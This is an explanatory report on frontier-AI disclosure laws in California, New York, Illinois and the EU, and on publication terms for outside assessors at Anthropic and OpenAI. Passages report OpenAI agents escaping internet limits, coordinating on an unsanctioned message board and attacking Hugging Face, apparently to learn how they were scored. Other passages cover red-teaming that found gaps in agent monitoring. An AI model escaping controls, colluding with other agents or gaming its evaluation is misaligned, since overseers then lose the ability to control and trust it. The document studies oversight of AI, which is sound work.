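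SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

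The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must normally send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, sometimes long before release. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

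Neither kind of confidential report is open to requests under California's public-records law, so a journalist could not get a developer's incident report the way CBS News got the Boar's Head inspection reports. The office will instead produce a yearly report on incidents, with anonymised totals, for the legislature and the governor.

The developer decides what to redact from the documents it publishes, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the removed text for five years and, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, describe and justify each redaction. If a developer removes two pages on how it tested a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, readers should at least learn that it did so for public safety. Readers of a platform's audit under EU law get no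 such explanation.

An earlier version of SB 53 was more demanding. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis describes the result as a "very light-touch approach". Without the audits, the law does not require an independent check of whether a developer follows its published framework.

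### New York: a list of developers and faster reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same framework and transparency reports as SB 53, with the same thresholds and grounds for redaction.

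New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and sends them to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier draft included outside audits, but the final Act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

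New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. If a company on the list has no framework on its website, readers will know that it was required to publish one. The students who searched for hiring audits could not tell whether a missing audit was a violation. SB 53 has no such list, and outsiders may not know how much computing power a company used or, if it is privately owned, how much it earned. New York's list could still be incomplete, because a developer might fail to file despite the penalty of $1,000 a day.

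The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the new office consider further publication requirements, including for information released after a critical safety incident. For example, the office could require a developer to publish an account of an incident after fixing its cause. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so New York may end up with more public information even though both laws start by requiring nearly the same documents.

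### Illinois: what happens to the audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the Illinois House 110–0. The law copies much of SB 53 and, like the RAISE Act, requires incident reports within 72 hours and a public list of large developers.

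The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

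The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, name the people who worked on it, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

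If a developer hires an auditor in January 2028 and receives the report on 1 July, the public should be able to read the redacted version by 31 July. But SB 315 sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit could push the first publication into 2029. After receiving the report, the developer has much less time to fix problems before publication than American accounting firms get to fix private criticisms. Thirty days is enough to prepare redactions but may not be enough to rebuild a weak safeguard, so the developer could have a reason to redact a flaw it hasn't fixed.

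Illinois officials might see no more of the report than the public does. The developer must give the agency and the attorney general access on request, but "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's public-records law, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The law doesn't entitle them to one, although the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The European Commission, by contrast, gets the complete audit of every large platform.

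The audit is a partial check on redactions. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act and must check compliance with the section that contains the redaction rules. If a developer cut an embarrassing test result from a transparency report and called it a trade secret, the auditor could object. No independent party has to approve redactions to the audit report before publication, though the next year's auditor could examine them.

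To protect secrets or security, developers can also require auditors to read documents on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend a conclusion that the developer later disputes.

The audit covers the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and related duties. It doesn't directly test whether a model is safe. If a developer promises little in its framework, the auditor could find that the developer kept every promise, and readers might take that as reassurance about the model. The EU's platform audits had the same weakness where platforms had chosen their own benchmarks. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for incidents that the developer failed to report.

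A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The public list should put more pressure on developers than the fine, because journalists will be able to see which developers have posted nothing.

### A future federal law

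Bills to regulate frontier AI nationally were pending in Congress in December 2026. If one passes, it could change what the states receive and what the public sees. California and New York would let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of their own incident-reporting rules, but the developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports.

Illinois goes further, because a developer that meets a designated federal law could count as complying with the whole state Act, including the duty to publish its audit. The federal law would need to require independent audits under rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The clause doesn't mention publication, so Illinois officials would have to decide whether a confidential federal audit was equivalent to a public one.

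### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates many AI systems by what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Providers (usually the companies that developed the systems) must register most of these high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems.

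Anyone will be able to look up the database's public entries, which give the provider's name, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available and, normally, the instructions for use. If an outside body has certified the system, the entry also includes the certificate. The database is more detailed than the airline industry's public registry, but for most listed uses the provider checks its own system, so there is no outside audit to publish.

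Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. One reason to hide some details is that criminals may learn to evade a system if police publish how it selects suspects. But the restricted section hides the whole entry, so an asylum seeker can't use the database to find out whether a system that assesses applications exists or who made it, even though a wrong result could do them serious harm.

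The EU could follow American nuclear regulators and publish basic facts, such as the number of restricted systems in each country and their general purpose, while withholding the details. A criminal would gain little from learning that a country's border agency uses two systems to check documents, but a member of parliament could use this to ask whether anyone had tested them for bias.

Companies can also claim that a system on the list does not pose a significant risk, for example because it only tidies up application forms before a person reads them. The high-risk rules do not then apply to the system, but the provider must still register it. The Commission's original proposal for amending the Act would have abolished this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

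EU legislators kept the duty to register but reduced the information required. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". National authorities can ask for the assessment behind a company's claim. An EU provider has to make the claim publicly, so competitors and campaigners can dispute it, whereas employers in New York City can keep such a claim to themselves.

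The same regulation postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. It is therefore too early to judge whether companies will register everything they should.

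### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice or by other means.

The strictest part of the code covers models that could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Each report covers the risks the developer assessed, the tests it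 ran and the safeguards it chose.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also requires suitably qualified independent evaluators to test models. The evaluators' results form part of the evidence for the AI Office, so an outside test can inform the regulator even if the public never reads it.

Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a model report for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable existing one. Developers make these judgements first, but the AI Office has the fuller documents and can question their decisions.

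This arrangement works well for details that could be dangerous to publish. The AI Office can read how a model performed on a test of bioweapons knowledge, while the public reads only that the developer found a risk and added a filter. But the word "necessary" is open to interpretation. A developer could argue that outsiders do not need to know about a risk they can do nothing about. A researcher might reply that outsiders can find mistakes in the assessment only if they can read it.

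In 2026 EU legislators also required the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. This may help outsiders judge the code, but it won't show which developers follow it. Outsiders may learn more about AI features inside the largest platforms and search engines, because the AI Office will begin with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires these services to publish.

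The table compares disclosure under each set of rules. In every row, the public version depends at least partly on the company's judgement.

| Rules | What the public sees | What only government sees | What may be left out, and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Entries for most high-risk systems, and for systems whose providers consider them exempt | Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | The Act defines the restricted section. Providers first decide how to classify their own systems. |
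| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information. The developer decides. |
| California SB 53 | Frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws. The developer decides and must describe each redaction. |
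| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a list of large developers | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of each yearly audit | As in California. Officials have no clear right to the unredacted audit. | As in California |

### The first year of evidence

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is still little public evidence of how well developers comply with it. California's first yearly report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. All three will give anonymised totals, so a low number could mean that models caused few serious incidents or that developers reported few of them.

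In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of SB 53. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what developers tell them. The study calls the law a "critical first step" but leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

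SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, but a short, vague description might be enough. California has not yet settled how detailed a framework should be, and until it does, developers can disclose very different amounts. One might state the test score at which it would delay a release, while another promises only to consider the results carefully. Outsiders could later check whether the first developer kept its promise.

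Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well, but several contributors now work for organisations with a stake in it. One has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers the law affects.

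There is better evidence that a developer's own account can miss important flaws. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have been honest in its published framework and still left them out. A duty to publish can reveal only what the developer already knows, which is the main argument for Illinois's decision to add an audit.

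### How well the triggers track harm

The first test in all three state laws is the amount of computing power used to train a model. This test is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and doesn't have to agree with a regulator about how dangerous the model is. More computing power also tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage.

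But the compute thresholds match risk only loosely. Suppose that Brackwater, the invented company behind the chemistry assistant Tern, used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, a twentieth of the American threshold and half the European one. Tern answered 140 dangerous requests in Ostrey's audit, yet no state would require Brackwater to publish anything about the filter. Tern wouldn't appear in the EU database either, because helping chemists isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A general chatbot that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would fall under all three state laws even if it refused every question about chemistry.

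California's legislators acknowledged the problem in the law's opening findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need more legislation. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds to keep them focused on the most advanced models and well-resourced developers. It must also consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered. These reviews could keep the thresholds current but still leave out a small, specialised model that is unusually good at designing poisons.

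Revenue tracks possible harm even less closely. It mainly measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, which matters because a yearly audit could be a heavy burden for a small firm. But a start-up with $50 million in revenue could release a model as dangerous as a large competitor's without having to publish its risk assessments.

The revenue test also takes effect with a delay because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a frontier model developer first passes $500 million in revenue in March 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its duty under Illinois law to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, on 1 April. By then it may have released several new models. New York originally planned to define large developers by computing power, which would have avoided this delay, but switched to revenue to match California.

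The EU's list of uses is better at covering harm to individuals. If Pellwick, the invented retailer, used a fairly simple program to decide whom to interview, the program's provider would have to register it in the EU, regardless of its computing power or the provider's revenue, because it can keep people from getting jobs. But someone can use a general-purpose model for something its developer never listed, so the EU needs separate rules for those models.

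Incident severity should be the most direct trigger, since it depends on harm that has happened or nearly happened, but most definitions in the state laws require death, injury or a catastrophe. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, that is a critical safety incident. If a model helps someone make a chemical weapon that injures 40 people, the developer could argue that it isn't one, because the threshold is more than 50 people and nobody lost control of the model.

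Near misses also fit the definitions poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage, the incident would count under the state definitions only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the incident meets that test, but the developer has 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

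The EU's code covers a wider range of harm than the state laws, and its reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be easier to classify under the code than under the state laws.

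Under all of these rules, officials learn of more serious incidents sooner, but greater severity doesn't give the public a right to know. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services should hear of it by 25 January. Unless officials or the developer announce it, the incident may first appear publicly about a year later, as part of an anonymised total.

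## Outside assessors inside AI companies: who controls publication

Illinois won't require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028, but outside assessors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In an embedded assessment, an outside group gets nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Bank examiners have similar access, but they answer to a regulator, and the law limits who may read their findings. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company and the assessor agree between themselves what to publish.

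Since late 2025, the companies have given up some of their power to block a report, and some assessors have gained the right to tell readers that something is missing. But the companies can still remove much of the evidence.

### Approval before publication

In late 2025, OpenAI's contracts with the groups that tested its models before release let them publish their work for research or education, but only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of these contracts, which also treated their own terms and anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential.

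Under a contract like this, Ostrey might test an unreleased version of Tern, find the weakness in Spanish and ask Brackwater for permission to publish. Brackwater could refuse, and Ostrey probably couldn't tell anyone about the refusal. One of OpenAI's excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then customers might be using a different version.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It cited reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. Those reports show that OpenAI approved some work, but they can't show how much it turned down.

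Companies also controlled the release of information in a joint exercise that METR ran in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so a company can't put off the next report by delaying a product.

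After testing Anthropic's agent monitoring in March, METR concluded that the monitoring needed work. That conclusion was safe to release because it doesn't reveal how an AI agent could get past the monitoring.

### Two reports on OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

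Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR's report has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the code and prompts METR used. She believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That is a demanding standard, and only someone who has seen the original records could confirm that METR met it.

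METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* came out on 22 October. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several gaps. For example, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

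The report describes the system as it stood on 21 July, three months before the public read about it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Whatever the reason for the delay, it worked like a remediation window, because OpenAI could already point to a remedy when readers learned about the gap.

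### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

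Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

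METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't be surprised if the true one were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions about risk freely but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard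 to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

These redactions are hard to call narrow, but METR had started the work two months before the October announcement, and the terms it describes were broader than the ones Anthropic announced. The next reports should show whether the new terms make a difference. Either way, a company that can't veto a report can still redact so much that readers see little support for the report's conclusion.

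Readers did get some of the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do. A sceptical reader can follow this part of the argument and prefer 1.4, but can't tell how strongly the missing evidence favours 2.

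METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for a single test score, but METR had to make judgement calls, and another expert with the same evidence might have made them differently.

### Comparing the private report with the public one

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report that Anthropic had released in August. METR had read a private version as well as the public one. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the same right to redact the review.

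*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the risk report, which also differed in tone. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

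A factor of 1.97 is indeed less than 2, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version might have imagined a factor of 1.3. An outsider had to read both versions to notice the difference, and needed permission to publish it. METR could read both, and its terms allowed it to describe private material that Anthropic chose not to redact.

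### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on research speed. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026) wrote for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

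In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping such material out of the public report and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason explains why it doesn't publish the evidence, since competitors could read it too. It doesn't explain why a committee couldn't read the evidence in confidence, unless Anthropic fears a leak, a concern that isn't in the letter. American nuclear regulators give committees of Congress a restricted report as well as a public one, but the law requires them to, whereas METR's work at Anthropic was voluntary.

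Anthropic may have had two motives for the redactions. Its chief executive has called on AI companies to slow down, and if faster progress is dangerous, so is helping competitors speed up. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers can't tell from the published report which motive mattered more, because both would lead to the same redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In 2025, by contrast, they needed its written approval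 to publish anything.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

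The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the company skipped a planned safety test. If the test records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo finds no evidence and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects the company against gossip and mistakes, and may reassure engineers who would otherwise say little. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

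Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

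Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If that model deceives the testers and a released model doesn't, the public report will cover only the released model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about redactions to this committee, so it can appeal to someone other than the managers whose work it examines. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it can't replace an outside reader.

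In its report, Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare them more easily. They could see, for instance, that one group had more access than another but less freedom to publish.

The other two agreements have different aims. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI intends METR to study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run and to test its monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

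The main terms compare as follows:

| Assessment | What the company may redact | Can the company delay or block publication? | What the assessor may say about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing contracts at OpenAI, 2025 | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Yes. OpenAI must approve publication in writing. | Little, because the contract's terms are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's reports. | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
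| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for a delay. | How redactions and unconfirmed staff statements limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask for a delay. Results on internal-only models stay private. | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

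### Arguments over access

An assessor can publish only what its access allows it to find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though it expects to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

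By early December, Apollo's head of research had publicly said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

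Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the agreed scope, but they know about the dispute less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, while OpenAI still has time to widen the access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. The 2025 contracts made their own terms confidential, so the same complaint might have breached them.

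### Why assessors want to publish the evidence

Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of AI risk is too young for anyone to rely on a verdict without the evidence behind it. Companies find it socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private, she says, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. She also wants to involve scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from moving fast. And if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, readers can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire friendly ones without being noticed.

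Anthropic redacts evidence because competitors would learn from it, which is almost the reverse of Cotra's first reason. Both can be right about different evidence. A description of how Anthropic tests its models for deception could help a competitor make its own models safer, while figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power between experiments could help that competitor catch up. METR's autumn question was how fast Anthropic's research was moving, so much of the relevant evidence was probably the kind that helps competitors catch up. An assessment of safeguards should need fewer redactions to keep information from competitors, although it may need more to keep details from attackers.

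Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property. Her argument is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was at Anthropic, because outsiders then have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty.

OpenAI's other reason for reviewing reports in 2025 was to check facts. That is a good reason to show the company a draft, but a weak reason to let it block publication. If OpenAI still disagreed with a finding, the report could print the company's reply beside the finding, much as ISO's draft guidelines suggest.

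### What the White House Accord leaves open

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord itself gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

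| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

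None of these deadlines is for publishing an auditor's results, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. If Nvidia hires an auditor on 30 December and the auditor eventually reports only to a committee of Nvidia's board, Nvidia will have met its deadline for hiring one. The public would know that an audit was under way but might never learn its scope or conclusion.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts this, a company can meet its commitments with an assessment whose results stay partly private, and the terms of each contract will matter more than the accord. A company that wanted to give the public more information could announce the auditor's name, the scope and a publication date when it signs the contract, which would make it awkward to withhold an unfavourable report.

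### Whether companies act on published findings

The Hugging Face and monitoring reports were exceptional for the depth of access behind them. Most outside evaluations of AI models are smaller, and hundreds are public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from a research centre at Harvard, examined whether companies had responded to them. It collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down in steps:

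| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Separate findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 |

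Companies had responded adequately, by the study's definition, to only 25 of the 179 findings. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. If Ostrey published its finding about Spanish requests and Brackwater retrained the filter but announced only "improved multilingual safety", the study would record no response. Companies may therefore have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings.

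The figure is still worrying because a customer who has read about the weakness in Spanish can't tell whether Brackwater has fixed it. The airline audit programme avoids this problem by checking every correction before it closes a finding. EU law requires platforms to publish what they have done about each recommendation. The Belfer study compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal rules for response, verification and follow-up would make companies respond more consistently.

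The study can't show whether publication changes what companies do, because all the findings in its sample came from published reports and it has no private findings to compare them with. Companies might respond to even fewer findings if evaluators reported them only in private, or they might fix more because they could do so without embarrassment. The sample also ends in August 2026, before the autumn agreements under which assessors work alongside the people who could fix the problems.

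OpenAI has shown that a company can answer outside criticism point by point. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI says it changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Those recommendations concerned a test rather than a fault in the model, which probably made them easier to discuss in public.

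## How disclosure could depend on the harm an AI system can cause

Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have had to negotiate publication terms contract by contract. Several groups have proposed general rules that would let everyone know in advance who may read what. The groups mostly agree that different readers should get different amounts of detail, but they disagree about how much the public should see and who should settle disputes.

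### Proposals for who should read what

Raji and colleagues want every audit to produce a report that goes into a registry. Readers could look up a summary, either freely or after their request was vetted. The audited company could not soften the report first or use a non-disclosure agreement to keep it secret, and regulators would be told directly about a bad result.

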